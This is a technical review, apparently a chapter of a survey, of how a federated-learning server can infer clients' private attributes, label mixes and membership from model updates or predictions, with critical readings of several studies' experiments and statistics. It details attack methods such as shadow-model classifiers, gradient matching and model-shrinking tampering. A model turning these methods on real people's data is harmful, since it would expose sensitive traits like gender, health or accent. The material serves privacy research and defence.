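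Melis and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random batch with the property than to a random batch without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. They tried 16 pairings of a task with an unrelated property on a collection of face photographs, and AUC was between 0.91 and 1. For example, when the model was learning to recognise gender, the attack perfectly identified batches of photographs of Black people, although the correlation between the two labels was only −0.005.

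This is possible because every layer's weight gradient, like the output layer's, is an error multiplied by the features that entered the layer. If an early layer responds to glasses, a batch of people wearing glasses produces a different gradient, even if glasses don't help the model recognise gender. Melis and colleagues plotted the internal features of their gender model and found that the lower layers grouped photographs by race and only the higher layers grouped them by gender.

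These tests were fairly easy, because in half of the target's batches every photograph had the property and in the other half none did. In a harder test, the attacker tried to detect a particular person's face in batches where half the photographs showed other people. AUC stayed above 0.8 for three of the five people tested. With more participants, the attacker sees only the sum of their gradients. AUC fell to about 0.8 with 12 participants and fell further with more.

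In Melis and colleagues' tests under FedAvg, 80% of one participant's photographs showed a certain person, and the attacker saw only the average of all the participants' models. The classifier detected two people but failed to detect two others, although the researchers had trained it the same way for all four. An aggregator that sees each update separately would have an easier task.

### From one batch to one speaker

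Feng and colleagues' attack on emotion recognition infers a label for the client itself. The shared model classifies recordings as neutral, happy, sad or angry, and the attacker tries to infer the speaker's gender. They use three emotional speech datasets, IEMOCAP, CREMA-D and MSP-Improv. Before training, the client converts each recording into one list of 512 to 988 numbers. They tried six ways of doing this, one using standard acoustic measurements and five using pretrained speech networks. The emotion model is a small network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units.

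When the clients hold IEMOCAP, the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker uses the other two collections as public data.
2. It simulates five federations, each on 80% of these data, with the real federation's network, learning rate, batch size and number of local epochs. The five resulting emotion models are called shadow models.
3. During the 200 rounds of each simulation, it saves the clients' updates and labels each one with the speaker's gender. Under FedAvg, it first converts each update to a pseudo-gradient. (The paper's formula for this has $n$ where the learning rate $\eta$ should be, which is a misprint.)
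4. It trains an attack classifier on the labelled updates. For each layer of the emotion model, the classifier treats the table of weight changes like an image and passes it through three convolutional layers. It then adds the layer's bias changes and estimates the gender. The final answer is a weighted average of the three layers' estimates, in which layers with larger updates count for more.
5. It applies the classifier to an update from a real client.

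The shadow models only have to respond to men's and women's voices in the same way as the real model does. They don't have to recognise emotion well, and the attacker doesn't need the emotion labels of the real recordings.

To score the attack, Feng and colleagues picked one update at random from each client's training history, predicted the client's gender, and repeated this ten times. They ran the same test with each of the other collections as the clients' data. The table gives the range of success rates across the six ways of representing speech.

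| Clients' data | Speakers in the clients' data | Speakers in the public data | FedSGD | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 10 | 103 | 82–95% | 79–94% |
| CREMA-D | 91 | 22 | 73–87% | 70–84% |
| MSP-Improv | 12 | 101 | 88–97% | 80–94% |

Men and women are equally common in IEMOCAP and MSP-Improv, so always guessing one gender would be right half the time. On CREMA-D, always guessing "male" would be right for 53% of speakers. The attack beat these baselines in every case.

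FedSGD leaked more than FedAvg in 15 of the 18 comparisons. Feng and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since a change accumulated over several steps contains less information about the training examples than a raw gradient. They suggest FedAvg as a simple defence, but it lowered the attack's success by only about one percentage point on average for IEMOCAP and CREMA-D, and by six for MSP-Improv.

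The FedAvg clients also did very little local training. Clients averaged 23 to 42 training recordings and went through them once in batches of 20, which takes two or three steps. The results are therefore little evidence about clients that train for dozens or hundreds of steps, which also makes it difficult to count task labels.

In *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition*, Feng, Peri and Narayanan (2022) reused the same attack classifier, mainly to study how added noise and access to several updates affect the attack. Without noise and with one update, the classifier correctly inferred the gender of 78% to 93% of speakers, averaged over the two genders. This is consistent with the first study but isn't an independent replication, because both used the same classifier and speech collections.

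### Where the gender signal is

Feng and colleagues also tested the classifier on each layer separately. Almost all of the usable information was in the first layer.

| Layer of the emotion model | FedSGD | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|
| First | 73–97% | 70–94% |
| Second | 60–81% | 52–61% |
| Output | 55–65% | 50–59% |

The first layer alone came within 0.6 percentage points of the full attack in every case. This may be partly due to the design, because the first layer has 80% to 88% of the model's weights. If the classifier measures an update's size by its number of entries, the first layer nearly determines the vote by itself. The weak results for the other layers on their own are better evidence.

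The algebra suggests why the first layer is so informative. Write $x$ for the numbers that describe a recording, $w_j$ for the weights leading from them to hidden unit $j$, and $\delta_j$ for the error passed back to that unit. For a batch of $B$ recordings, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \delta_j^{(i)}\, x^{(i)}$$

The update to the first layer's weights is a weighted sum of the client's own speech measurements, and each entry corresponds to the same measurement in every network. In later layers, a weight usually connects two hidden units, whose roles depend on the random starting weights. A pattern learned from a shadow model's first layer is therefore more likely to carry over to the real model than one learned from a later layer.

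The attacker cannot read the speaker's average pitch from this sum, because Feng and colleagues standardised each speaker's measurements before training, so that every measurement had a mean of zero and the same spread for every speaker. This removes differences in average pitch between men and women, so the classifier must rely on differences in how the measurements vary together or how they change with emotion. For example, anger might affect pitch and loudness differently in men's and women's voices. The study doesn't identify which differences the classifier uses.

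### How many people were tested

IEMOCAP and MSP-Improv have few speakers, so Feng and colleagues split each speaker's recordings into ten parts and treated each part as a client to get enough clients. They compare this to one person owning several devices, which is reasonable for simulating federated training.

But the ten clients made from one speaker have the same voice and gender, so the attack is likely to be right or wrong about most of them together. In the extreme case, where it is right or wrong about all ten, a success rate of 90% on IEMOCAP would mean it was right about nine of ten people. The 95% confidence interval for nine successes out of ten is about 56% to nearly 100%.

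The evidence for gender leakage itself is still strong. Random guessing would correctly classify at least nine out of ten people only about 1% of the time, and the attack also succeeded on the other two collections. The attacker trained and tested on different collections, so the attack can't have succeeded merely by recognising speakers from the training data.

CREMA-D gives the best estimate of how well the attack works on new people, because each of its 91 speakers is one client. If the attack is right about 80% of them, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Feng and colleagues think the success rate was lower on CREMA-D because its speakers are more varied. But the attacker also had only 22 speakers to learn from here, compared with more than 100 in the other tests. The experiment changes both at once, so either explanation could be right.

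Feng and colleagues give no usable evidence for their claim that the attack grew stronger as they increased dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units during training. The table they cite repeats their results for the three layers, with only one of its 108 entries changed. Its columns for dropout rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 contain the figures for the first, second and output layers. Taken at face value, the first row shows the attack on IEMOCAP falling from 87% to 55%, the opposite of the claim.

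Melis and colleagues found a small effect in the direction that Feng and colleagues describe. They used updates to a text classifier to infer which region the writers of student reviews came from. As the dropout rate rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the attack's AUC increased from 0.94 to 0.99. Dropout is therefore unlikely to be a good defence, but this evidence comes from a different model and kind of data.

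### Newer results on speech

Tan, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the attack from gender to age and race in *Investigating Effective Speaker Property Privacy Protection in Federated Learning*. They used only CREMA-D, with 30 speakers for the simulated federation and the rest as real clients. Averaged over the classes of each attribute, the attack correctly inferred gender for 80% to 84% of speakers, age for 84% to 87% and race for about 78% to 85%. Each client was a different person, so these results don't have the problem of divided speakers. However, the public and private recordings came from the same collection, which makes the attack easier.

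*Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, 2025) attacks much larger speech-to-text models. A passive server sends out a pretrained model, a client fine-tunes it on one recording of one speaker, and the server receives the result. The attacker fine-tunes the same pretrained model in the same way on public recordings. It then summarizes each fine-tuned model by the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of every block of parameters, which reduces one model's 244 million parameters to 1,916 numbers. It averages the summaries of the public recordings' models within each group, such as men and women, and assigns the target to the group whose average is closest to the target's summary.

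The table shows accuracy with two possible groups, so random guessing would score 50%. Dysarthria is a speech disorder that can result from conditions such as cerebral palsy.

| Sensitive label | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 64% | 63% | 46% |
| Age, 18–24 or 35–44 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Native or non-native accent | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Dysarthria | 59% | 76% | 81% |
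| Calm or angry | 52% | 67% | 83% |

The gender result contrasts sharply with the emotion studies. With 50 test speakers, even 64% is not clearly better than chance. But the attack used one recording per speaker instead of a few dozen and discarded almost all of the update, so it may have missed gender information that a more detailed classifier would find.

Another explanation, from Al-Ali and colleagues, is that updates leak most about traits that were rare in the pretraining data. A model trained on speech from many men and women makes small errors on both, while an unfamiliar accent causes larger and more distinctive changes. To test this, they took a Wav2Vec2 model whose updates had revealed, with at least 90% accuracy, which of ten accents a speaker had. After they fine-tuned it on 137 recordings of other people with those accents, accuracy fell to 20% or less for every accent.

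This test supports the explanation, but the paper doesn't state whether the attacker also rebuilt its simulated updates from the fine-tuned model. If it kept the old ones, the attack could have failed only because the starting model had changed. The explanation also fits some other results poorly. Whisper was pretrained on 680,000 hours of speech in many languages, yet the attack inferred accents from its updates with 93% accuracy. Wav2Vec2 was pretrained on speech from adults, which would normally include both age groups, yet the attack inferred age group perfectly from its updates.

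Perfect accuracy on age is surprising because a speaker's gender is usually easier to hear than whether they are 24 or 35. The test included 70 men, and the two age groups may have differed in something else, such as recording quality. The results for dysarthria and emotion are also uncertain because they come from only 15 and 24 speakers, respectively.

In Wav2Vec2, every layer that Al-Ali and colleagues tested revealed age, and some middle and late layers were better than the whole model for inferring dysarthria and emotion. So although withholding the first layer's update might protect gender in Feng and colleagues' small network, it would not be a general defence.

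*IntraShuffler* (2026) describes an attack on a system that adds noise to updates and hides which client sent each one. The attacker trains a model on similar public data to infer coarse properties of the data behind each anonymous update, and tries to link updates from the same client.

### Inferring an attribute for every record

A client such as a hospital or census office may hold records of many people. The attacker then has to infer the sensitive attribute separately for each record, using one update as evidence about all of them. These attacks usually assume that the attacker already knows everything in the records except the sensitive attribute. For example, it might know each person's age, occupation and income and want to infer their gender.

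Lyu and Chen (2021), in *A Novel Attribute Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning*, infer missing attributes by matching gradients. The attacker guesses the attributes, computes the gradient that the completed records would produce, and adjusts the guesses until that gradient points in nearly the same direction as the client's update. The attack needs no classifier, but each record contributes less to the update as the client's data set grows, and many different sets of guesses can fit the update about equally well.

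Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, found that this approach can fail when the model is trained for regression rather than classification. Four clients trained a small network with one hidden layer on census records, for one local epoch per round. When the network classified whether a person earned more than the median of $39,000, a passive attacker inferred gender with 71% accuracy. When it predicted the income itself, the attacker's accuracy was 60% if the client held 64 records and fell to 50% if it held more than 256.

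Diana and colleagues argue that regression is not inherently safer and needs a different attack. In their attack, the attacker first estimates the model that would best fit the target client's data alone. The attacker then tries each possible value of the sensitive attribute in a record and picks the one that brings this model's prediction closest to the known income.

For a linear model and an attribute with two values, they prove a minimum accuracy. Let $E$ be the model's mean squared error on the client's data and $\theta_s$ the amount by which the sensitive attribute changes the prediction. The attack gets a record wrong only if the model's error on that record is at least half of $\theta_s$. Since the total squared error is limited, this cannot happen too often:

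$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - \frac{4E}{\theta_s^2}$$

If gender changes the predicted income by $20,000 and the typical error, $\sqrt{E}$, is $5,000, the attack is right for at least 75% of records. If the typical error is $10,000, the formula gives no guarantee. A model that fits the client's data closely is therefore the most useful to an attacker, provided the sensitive attribute has a large effect on its predictions.

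Estimating the client's best model is straightforward in linear regression. If the client uses all its data at every step, local training always moves the model towards the same optimum $\theta^*$ according to the same matrix $M$:

$$\theta_{\text{returned}} - \theta^* = M\left(\theta_{\text{received}} - \theta^*\right)$$

For a model with $d$ parameters, a passive attacker can solve for both $M$ and $\theta^*$ from $d+1$ pairs of received and returned models. Smaller batches add random error, which makes the estimate approximate. For neural networks, where this equation doesn't hold, the passive attacker uses the last model the client returned.

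An active attacker can be much more accurate by repeatedly sending the client a model based on the client's previous update, so that the model eventually fits the client's data closely. The next table gives the accuracy of both versions of the attack on neural networks trained for regression.

| Data and sensitive label | Gradient matching, passive | Diana and colleagues, passive | Diana and colleagues, 50 active rounds |
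|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana incomes, gender | 60% | 75% | 94% |
| Incomes from across the United States, gender | 55% | 56% | 78% |
| Medical charges, smoking | 87% | 96% | 97% |

The passive attack reached 75% on Louisiana under favourable conditions. According to the 2024 version of the paper, the researchers had sorted the records so that gender and income were strongly linked within each client. The nationwide test is more natural because each of its 51 clients held records from one region, and in that test the passive attack was only slightly better than chance. The smoking figures are high, but always answering "non-smoker" would also score well above 50%, because most insured people don't smoke.

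An attacker who knows someone's occupation, education and income can often guess their gender without seeing any update. Studying ordinary models, Jayaraman and Evans showed how much of an attack's apparent success such guesses can explain. Diana and colleagues compare their attack with other attacks on updates, but not with a guess from the known attributes alone. Their figures therefore show which attack is better, but not how much the updates add to what an attacker could already guess.

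On the Louisiana data, passive gradient matching fell to chance level when clients trained for five local epochs, while the accuracy of Diana and colleagues' passive attack barely changed. Their active attack was most accurate on clients with small data sets, which a model can fit more closely.

For classification, preliminary tests by Diana and colleagues suggest that gradient matching works better than trying both genders and keeping the better fit. Their income classifier gave men a higher probability of being wealthy than women with otherwise identical records, so trying both always gave "man" for a high income and "woman" for a low one, whatever else the record contained.

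## How closely the public data must match the client's data

Every attack that uses public data assumes that public records affect the model much as the client's records do. Few studies test this assumption properly, because most take their public data from the same collection as the clients' data.

### What the public data must supply

The public records need the same labels as the training task. An attacker can't use chest scans labelled only "normal" and "abnormal" to learn how pneumonia and tumours change a model differently. To train a classifier that infers a sensitive label, the attacker also needs examples of that label. Feng and colleagues inferred gender from an emotion recognition model, using recordings labelled with both the emotion and the speaker's gender. They used only four emotions, partly because all three of their speech collections include them, so the attacker's labels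 matched the clients'.

The public and client inputs must also produce similar responses from the model. This depends on the numbers the model receives, which may be more alike than the raw data. Standardising each speaker's measurements, as Feng and colleagues did, removes some differences between voices and microphones, but other differences remain. The speakers in CREMA-D are actors simulating emotions, while the recordings from the other two collections are improvised. Anger makes up 21% of the CREMA-D recordings and 10% of those from IEMOCAP.

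If the public data lack a class, the attacker may mistake the client's records of that class for records of another. For example, the earlier client has 75% of its records in class 1 and 25% in class 2. An attacker with reference updates for only classes 1 and 3 would get the best fit from 87.5% class 1 and 12.5% class 3, although the client has no records of class 3. The fit would be poor, since it predicts that the bias for class 2 falls four times as far as it really does, so a careful attacker might notice that something was missing. Nakarmi and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with an artificial class, but they tested only entirely artificial public data.

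### How a mismatch biases the result

Suppose a batch holds 100 scans, of which 20 show tumours. A partly trained model gives tumours a probability of 0.9 on the scans that show them and 0.05 on the others. The mean probability is 0.22 and the bias gradient is 0.02, so the formula with two probabilities per class gives the correct count:

$$N = 100 \times \frac{0.05 - 0.02}{1 + 0.05 - 0.9} = 20$$

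Suppose the public scans come from another hospital's scanner, and the model responds to them differently than to the client's scans. The gradient stays the same, but the attacker puts the wrong probabilities into the formula.

| Estimated probability on tumour scans | Estimated probability on other scans | Inferred tumours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 40 |
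| 0.70 | 0.10 | 20 |

The two errors happen to cancel in the last row, but the attacker can't tell that they do. A mismatch matters more as the model improves, because the denominator shrinks. If an untrained model gave every scan a tumour probability of 0.5, overestimating that probability by 0.05 on the scans without tumours would raise the estimated count only from 20 to 24.

Even public data from the same source as the client's are not a perfect match. A model usually makes more confident predictions on records it has trained on than on new ones, so the model a client returns may make more confident predictions on the client's records than on equally typical public ones.

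An attack classifier's cutoff can be wrong for the clients even when the groups differ by as much as they do in the public data. Suppose one feature of an update averages 1.0 for women and 0.6 for men in the public data, and the classifier uses a cutoff of 0.8. If the clients' microphones add 0.3 to this feature, men average 0.9 and the classifier labels most of them as women. An aggregator could correct a uniform shift by comparing each client with the average of all clients, provided that the clients and the public data had similar proportions of men and women.

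### How many examples are enough

More public data make an estimate less noisy but cannot correct a mismatch with the client's data. If the model's tumour probability varies between scans with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over five scans is typically off by about 0.09 and the average over 100 by 0.02. But if the public scans come from a different kind of scanner than the client's, averaging more of them does not reduce the error caused by that difference.

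Attacks that need only a few averages can work with very little data. RLU lost little accuracy when Chen and Vikalo used five images per class instead of 100, and almost none on two of the four data sets. RLU also estimates how the logits for a class vary together, but five images are too few to determine this when there are ten or more classes, so most of its accuracy probably comes from the average logits. These tests appear to use untrained models, for which, as Chen and Vikalo note, the server may need no public data. Zhang's tests are a better guide to trained models. After two epochs of training, Zhang recovered clearly more labels with 100 images per class than with one.

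The Preference Profiling Attack needs more data because the server uses the same small collection both to create simulated clients and to retrain models. In the facial-expression test, with 20 images for each of the seven expressions, the server had only 140 images to simulate real clients that each held 3,000. Accuracy was 81.9% with 100 images per class and 86% with 150, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that about 100 per class are enough.

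### Data from the same collection

The next table shows how the public data in the main experiments relate to the clients' data.

| Study | Public data | Relation to the clients' data |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Up to 150 images per class | Apparently the same collection, but no shared images |
| Ma and colleagues, virtual clients | Records for 1,200 simulated clients | Apparently the same collection |
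| Nakarmi and colleagues, main tests | 20% of each graph data set | Same data set, but no shared nodes |
| Nakarmi and colleagues, artificial data | Computer-generated graphs | No real data in common |
| Feng and colleagues | Two other speech collections | Different speakers and recordings |

Taking the public data from the same collection as the client's data favours the attacker because the images share a format, sources and labelling rules. A real aggregator would probably have to use another hospital's scans or another shop's sales records.

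The virtual-client study may have given the attacker an even greater advantage. Its 1,200 clients held 3,000 to 5,000 records each, about 4.8 million in total, but MNIST has only 70,000 images, so each image must appear in about 70 clients on average. Ma and colleagues don't report splitting the images between the clients that trained the classifier and those that tested it, so both groups may have held many of the same images. They criticise earlier attacks for depending heavily on the public data but did not vary the source or amount of public data in their own tests.

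Nakarmi and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They repeated their attack with graphs from a generator that imitated the tendency of nodes with the same label to link to each other, but chose the node features and link densities at random. The table gives the Manhattan distances for clients with randomly assigned classes.

| Data set | Public data from the same graph | Artificial public data | Random guess |
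|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.183 | 0.308 | 0.471 |
| PubMed | 0.093 | 0.286 | 0.582 |
| Citeseer | 0.107 | 0.317 | 0.336 |
| Amazon Computers | 0.225 | 0.713 | 1.050 |

The artificial data made the error 1.7 to 3.2 times as large, although the attack still beat a random guess. With artificial data, the attack did worse on other label mixes. Of the 20 combinations of data set and label mix, real public data gave the better result in 16, and the attack with artificial data beat the random guess in only 11. On Cora clients with equal shares of every class, the attack with artificial data had a distance of 0.562, so it inferred a large imbalance that did not exist.

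This is an extreme mismatch, and a real attacker could usually find a closer match. An attacker targeting a citation network would naturally choose another citation network with the same subject categories. Nakarmi and colleagues say that data from another domain would work if the labels were the same, but they did not test this.

The speech experiments are more encouraging for an attacker, because Feng and colleagues' attack worked even though its public and private data always came from different collections. They did not run the same attack with matching data, so their results don't show how much the mismatch reduced accuracy. Tan and colleagues' later study allows a rough comparison, because its public and private speakers both came from CREMA-D. Their attack correctly inferred gender for 80% to 84% of speakers, while Feng and colleagues' results for CREMA-D ranged from 70% to 87%. The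 mismatch therefore seems to have had little effect on accuracy, though the two studies also differed in the number of public speakers and in how they calculated accuracy.

The way clients represented speech made at least as much difference. Under FedAvg on CREMA-D, the attack's accuracy was 70% to 71% with two of the six representations and 81% to 84% with the other four.

### Attacking without public data

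An aggregator without public data can attack clients in the first round, when the untrained model gives almost the same probabilities to every record. The attack requires no tampering, since the aggregator normally chooses the initial model, but it works only on clients that take part in that round.

EC-LDA, the active attack by Cheng and colleagues, creates similar conditions later in training. It counts labels with Geng and colleagues' approximation, which works well only if all records have similar total activations. Cheng and colleagues found that the variation between nodes grows with the number of graph layers, and that the approximation's error grows with this variation.

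To reduce this variation, the server shrinks the whole model before sending it out. If $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, the server divides every parameter by the same number:

$$\theta' = \frac{\theta}{\max(1, \lVert\theta\rVert / C)}$$

With $C$ set to 0.01, the parameters are so small that all nodes produce nearly the same activations and all classes get nearly the same probability. The attacker would therefore learn little more from real examples than from random ones. The server generates 1,000 artificial nodes with features close to zero, runs them through the model to estimate the activations and probabilities, and solves for the label counts. It then discards the round's result and resumes training from the model it had before the attack, so each attack wastes one round.

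EC-LDA inferred label mixes that had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the true ones, on six graph data sets and three types of network, with five local epochs. Two passive attacks that used no public data scored between 0.25 and 0.68. EC-LDA also got perfect scores when the task was to predict whether two nodes were linked, but these scores mean little because Cheng and colleagues always used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs.

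Clients could easily detect this tampering, because after many rounds of training they would receive a model with almost all its parameters near zero.

### Other clients as the reference

An aggregator always has the updates from other clients, which resemble the target's update. In *FedMIA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues use them for membership inference, which tries to determine whether a client trained on a particular record. They argue that a server may be unable to obtain suitable public data and that simulating clients increases the resources an attack needs.

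The server computes the gradient that the record alone would produce on the global model, then measures its cosine similarity to each client's update. A client that trained on the record should have an unusually high similarity. The server fits a normal distribution to the other clients' similarities and calculates the share of that distribution below the target client's similarity. For example, if the other clients average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the target scores 0.04, the share is about 98%. The server averages this share over all rounds and infers that the target had the record if the average is high enough.

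Before fitting the distribution, the server discards any client more than three standard deviations above the mean, because that client may have had the record. With ten clients, the usual number in the experiments, this step cannot remove any, because none of nine values can be that far above their own mean.

With an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the version of FedMIA that uses gradient similarity identified 67% of the target's training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other records. The best earlier attack in the comparison identified 55%. With a larger network and photographs of skin conditions, the same version identified 32%, about the same as the best earlier attack. Another version, which uses the model's loss on the record, identified 36%.

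The method would be harder to use for label inference. The clients' data sets don't overlap, so at most one client trained on a given record, and the server can use nearly all the others as reliable examples of clients that did not. It has no comparable information about labels. Comparing hospitals' updates might show which ones treat more tumours than average, but to estimate each hospital's share of tumour cases, the server would need to know the share for at least a few hospitals.

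### When clients send predictions instead of updates

In federated distillation, each client runs its own model on a shared public data set and sends the predictions to the server, which combines them. Each client then trains its model to reproduce the combined predictions. Clients share no gradients or parameters, and they can use different kinds of model. But the protocol gives the attacker public data and every client's predictions on it.

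Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, show that an honest-but-curious server can infer a client's label distribution from these predictions. The server chooses a set $D$ of public records with equal numbers of each class, which is within its normal role because it selects the public records for each round. It then averages the client's predicted probabilities:

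$$\hat p = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{softmax}(z(x))$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of logits from the client's model for record $x$. The final estimate is an average over ten rounds.

The attack works because a model's mistakes favour the classes most common in its training data. In one test, a model trained on many cats and trucks gave pictures of horses an average probability of 0.57 for horse, 0.22 for cat and 0.07 for truck. The attack would fail on a perfectly accurate model, because the model's average prediction on a balanced set would give every class the same probability, whatever data the client held.

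For the same reason, the estimates tend to be too even. Suppose a hospital's scans are 75% normal and 25% pneumonia, with no tumours. Its model recognises the first two classes perfectly and, when shown a tumour, gives normal a probability of 0.75 and pneumonia 0.25. The server's estimate is 58% normal, 42% pneumonia and no tumours. The order is correct and the missing class is clear, but the gap between the other two is 16 percentage points instead of 50. Shi and colleagues likewise found that the estimates kept the labels in the right order even where the proportions were wrong.

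Shi and colleagues tested three federated distillation systems, FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus, with ten clients. The public data were usually a fifth of the collection that the clients' data came from, but in one experiment the clients held CIFAR-10 and the public data were CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The next table gives the results for DS-FL. Average error is the average difference between the true and inferred share of a class, in percentage points. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is $\sum_i \hat p_i \log(\hat p_i/p_i)$, which is zero for a perfect match. The column for equal shares gives the expected error of guessing that every class has the same share, if the clients' label mixes follow the distribution that Shi and colleagues used to create them.

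| Clients' label mixes | Equal shares, average error | CIFAR-10 public, average error | CIFAR-100 public, average error | CIFAR-10 public, KL | CIFAR-100 public, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Uneven | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Very uneven | 14 | 3 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

When the client's label mix was uneven, public data with the wrong classes worked as well as public data from the same collection as the client's. The attack doesn't compare predictions with correct labels, so pictures that belong to none of the client's classes can show which classes its model tends to predict. When the mix was nearly equal, the attack with CIFAR-100 was no better than guessing that all classes had equal shares. Shi and colleagues compare their results only with randomly generated label mixes, which had a KL divergence of about 0.4 in the nearly equal case, so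 their attack looks more successful there than it was.

Doubling the public set from 5,000 to 10,000 pictures lowered the KL divergence from 0.10 to 0.07 for uneven mixes. How clients use the public data can matter more than its size. In FedMD, clients first train on the labelled public data, which makes their models less biased towards their own labels. On shopping records with very uneven mixes, the KL divergence was 0.64 for FedMD and 0.14 for the other two systems. With CIFAR-100 as public data, FedMD had little or no advantage.

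Longer local training helps this attack, although it makes labels harder to count from updates. As local epochs rose from two to six, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.09, because the models fitted their own clients' data more closely.

Shi and colleagues conclude that federated distillation leaks less about labels than ordinary federated learning. They compare a KL divergence of 0.02 for their attack on CIFAR-10 with 0.01 for Gu and Bai's attack on model updates. But they measured 0.02 on clients that held nearly equal shares of each label, for which guessing equal shares would score about 0.05. A fair comparison would require running both attacks on the same clients, with uneven shares of labels.

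## How correlation between labels changes the result

Papers on these attacks use "correlation" for three things. A sensitive label can be correlated with the task label, for example if the men in a speech dataset are angry more often than the women. When a record can have several labels, those labels can be correlated with each other, as pneumonia is with fluid on the lungs. Labels can also be correlated with clients, which is called label skew. For example, a cancer centre has more tumour scans than a general hospital.

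When a sensitive label correlates with the task label, an attacker who has inferred the task label can make a better guess at the sensitive one. Correlation among task labels helps the attacker work out which labels belong to the same record. Label skew determines how far a client's labels differ from what the attacker would have guessed for any client.

### From the task label to the sensitive label

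Suppose each client is one person with one task label, which is 1 for half of the clients and 0 for the rest. The sensitive label holds for 70% of the clients with task label 1 and 20% of the others, or 45% of all clients. An attacker who sees no updates does best by always guessing "no", which is right 55% of the time.

Now suppose the attacker can infer the task label from an update with 90% accuracy, whichever label is true. Among the clients it classifies as 1, the sensitive label holds for 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 65%, so it guesses "yes". Among the clients it classifies as 0, the sensitive label holds for 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 25%, so it guesses "no" and is right for 75%. The two groups are the same size, so the attacker is right 70% of the time.

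Even an attacker that always inferred the task label correctly would guess the sensitive label with only 75% accuracy, because the two labels are imperfectly correlated. If it inferred the task label with less than 60% accuracy, it would gain nothing, because the sensitive label would hold for less than half of the clients in either inferred group and the best guess would always be "no".

Without any correlation, the sensitive label would apply to 45% of clients in both groups, and the attacker would again guess right 55% of the time. The attacker would do worse than that if its public data had the pattern above but the clients had the reverse, with 20% for task label 1 and 70% for task label 0. Its guesses would then be right only 30% of the time.

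If the sensitive and task labels are correlated in the simulated updates, an attack classifier may learn to recognise the task label and infer the sensitive label from it, even if nobody intended this. A high success rate doesn't show whether the classifier did this or found a more direct trace of the sensitive label.

### Leakage without correlation

Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020), in *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, distinguish a sensitive attribute's correlation with the task label from its correlation with the other features. If the attribute is correlated with neither, a model that captures the data faithfully should reveal nothing about it. If it is correlated with the other features, it can leak even when it is uncorrelated with the task label.

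Their example is a model that predicts education from gender and income. Suppose education depends only on skill, and men and women are equally skilled, so gender and education are uncorrelated. Men, however, earn more because they work in different occupations. If income is $30,000 plus $10,000 for each level of skill, and men earn an extra $8,000, the model has to subtract $8,000 from a man's income to calculate his skill. It therefore needs to use gender, although gender alone does not help predict education.

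Zhang and colleagues tested this on real data and with an artificial attribute whose influence on the features and the task label they could control. Their attacker was one of the parties that had pooled their data to train a model, and it could see only the finished model's predictions. It could infer how the sensitive attribute was distributed in another party's data even when the attribute had little or no correlation with the task label. In many cases the attack also worked after the researchers removed the attribute from the training data, because other features were correlated with it. An aggregator has more information than this attacker, since it sees the parameters and each client's update.

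Melis and colleagues provide evidence from model updates in their tests on face photographs, which paired each of four properties with four different tasks. The table gives the absolute values of the correlations and the AUC of the attack.

| Property of the people in the batch | Correlation with the task label | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.005–0.084 | 1.00 |
| Wearing sunglasses | 0.013–0.026 | 1.00 |
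| Asian | 0.018–0.119 | 0.91–0.97 |
| Wearing eyeglasses | 0.083–0.157 | 0.94–0.97 |

All of these correlations are weak compared with the 0.50 in the worked example. The attack did not work better where the correlation was stronger. A property's visibility in a photograph probably mattered more, since sunglasses are easier to see than ordinary glasses.

However, even a weak correlation can help an attacker who sees a whole batch. Eyeglasses and gender had a correlation of 0.157. If both labels were evenly balanced, about 58% of people with glasses would be of one gender, compared with 42% of those without. An attacker who only counted the gender labels in batches of 32 photographs could then tell batches of people with glasses from batches of people without, with an AUC of about 0.90, close to the attack's 0.94. With a correlation of 0.005, counting would give an AUC of only about 0.52,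 so the perfect score for that pair must come almost entirely from something else, probably gradients in the earlier layers.

In *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, Diana and colleagues varied the correlation indirectly by dividing the Louisiana census records among ten clients more and more unevenly. As the split became more uneven, the correlation between gender and income within clients grew stronger and every attack they tested became more accurate. Their passive attack was slightly worse than gradient matching when the split was even, but more than 20 percentage points better when it was most uneven.

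They attribute the increase in accuracy to the correlation. A stronger correlation could also make gender easier to guess from income alone, so the higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the updates leaked more.

### Several labels on one record

Few studies attack federated models that give each record several labels. *MGIC* (Liu and Wang, 2024) presents a multi-label attack that reconstructs training data from gradients. There seems to be no published experiment that varies how often labels occur together and measures how well an attacker can infer them from updates, so the likely effects have to be derived from the algebra.

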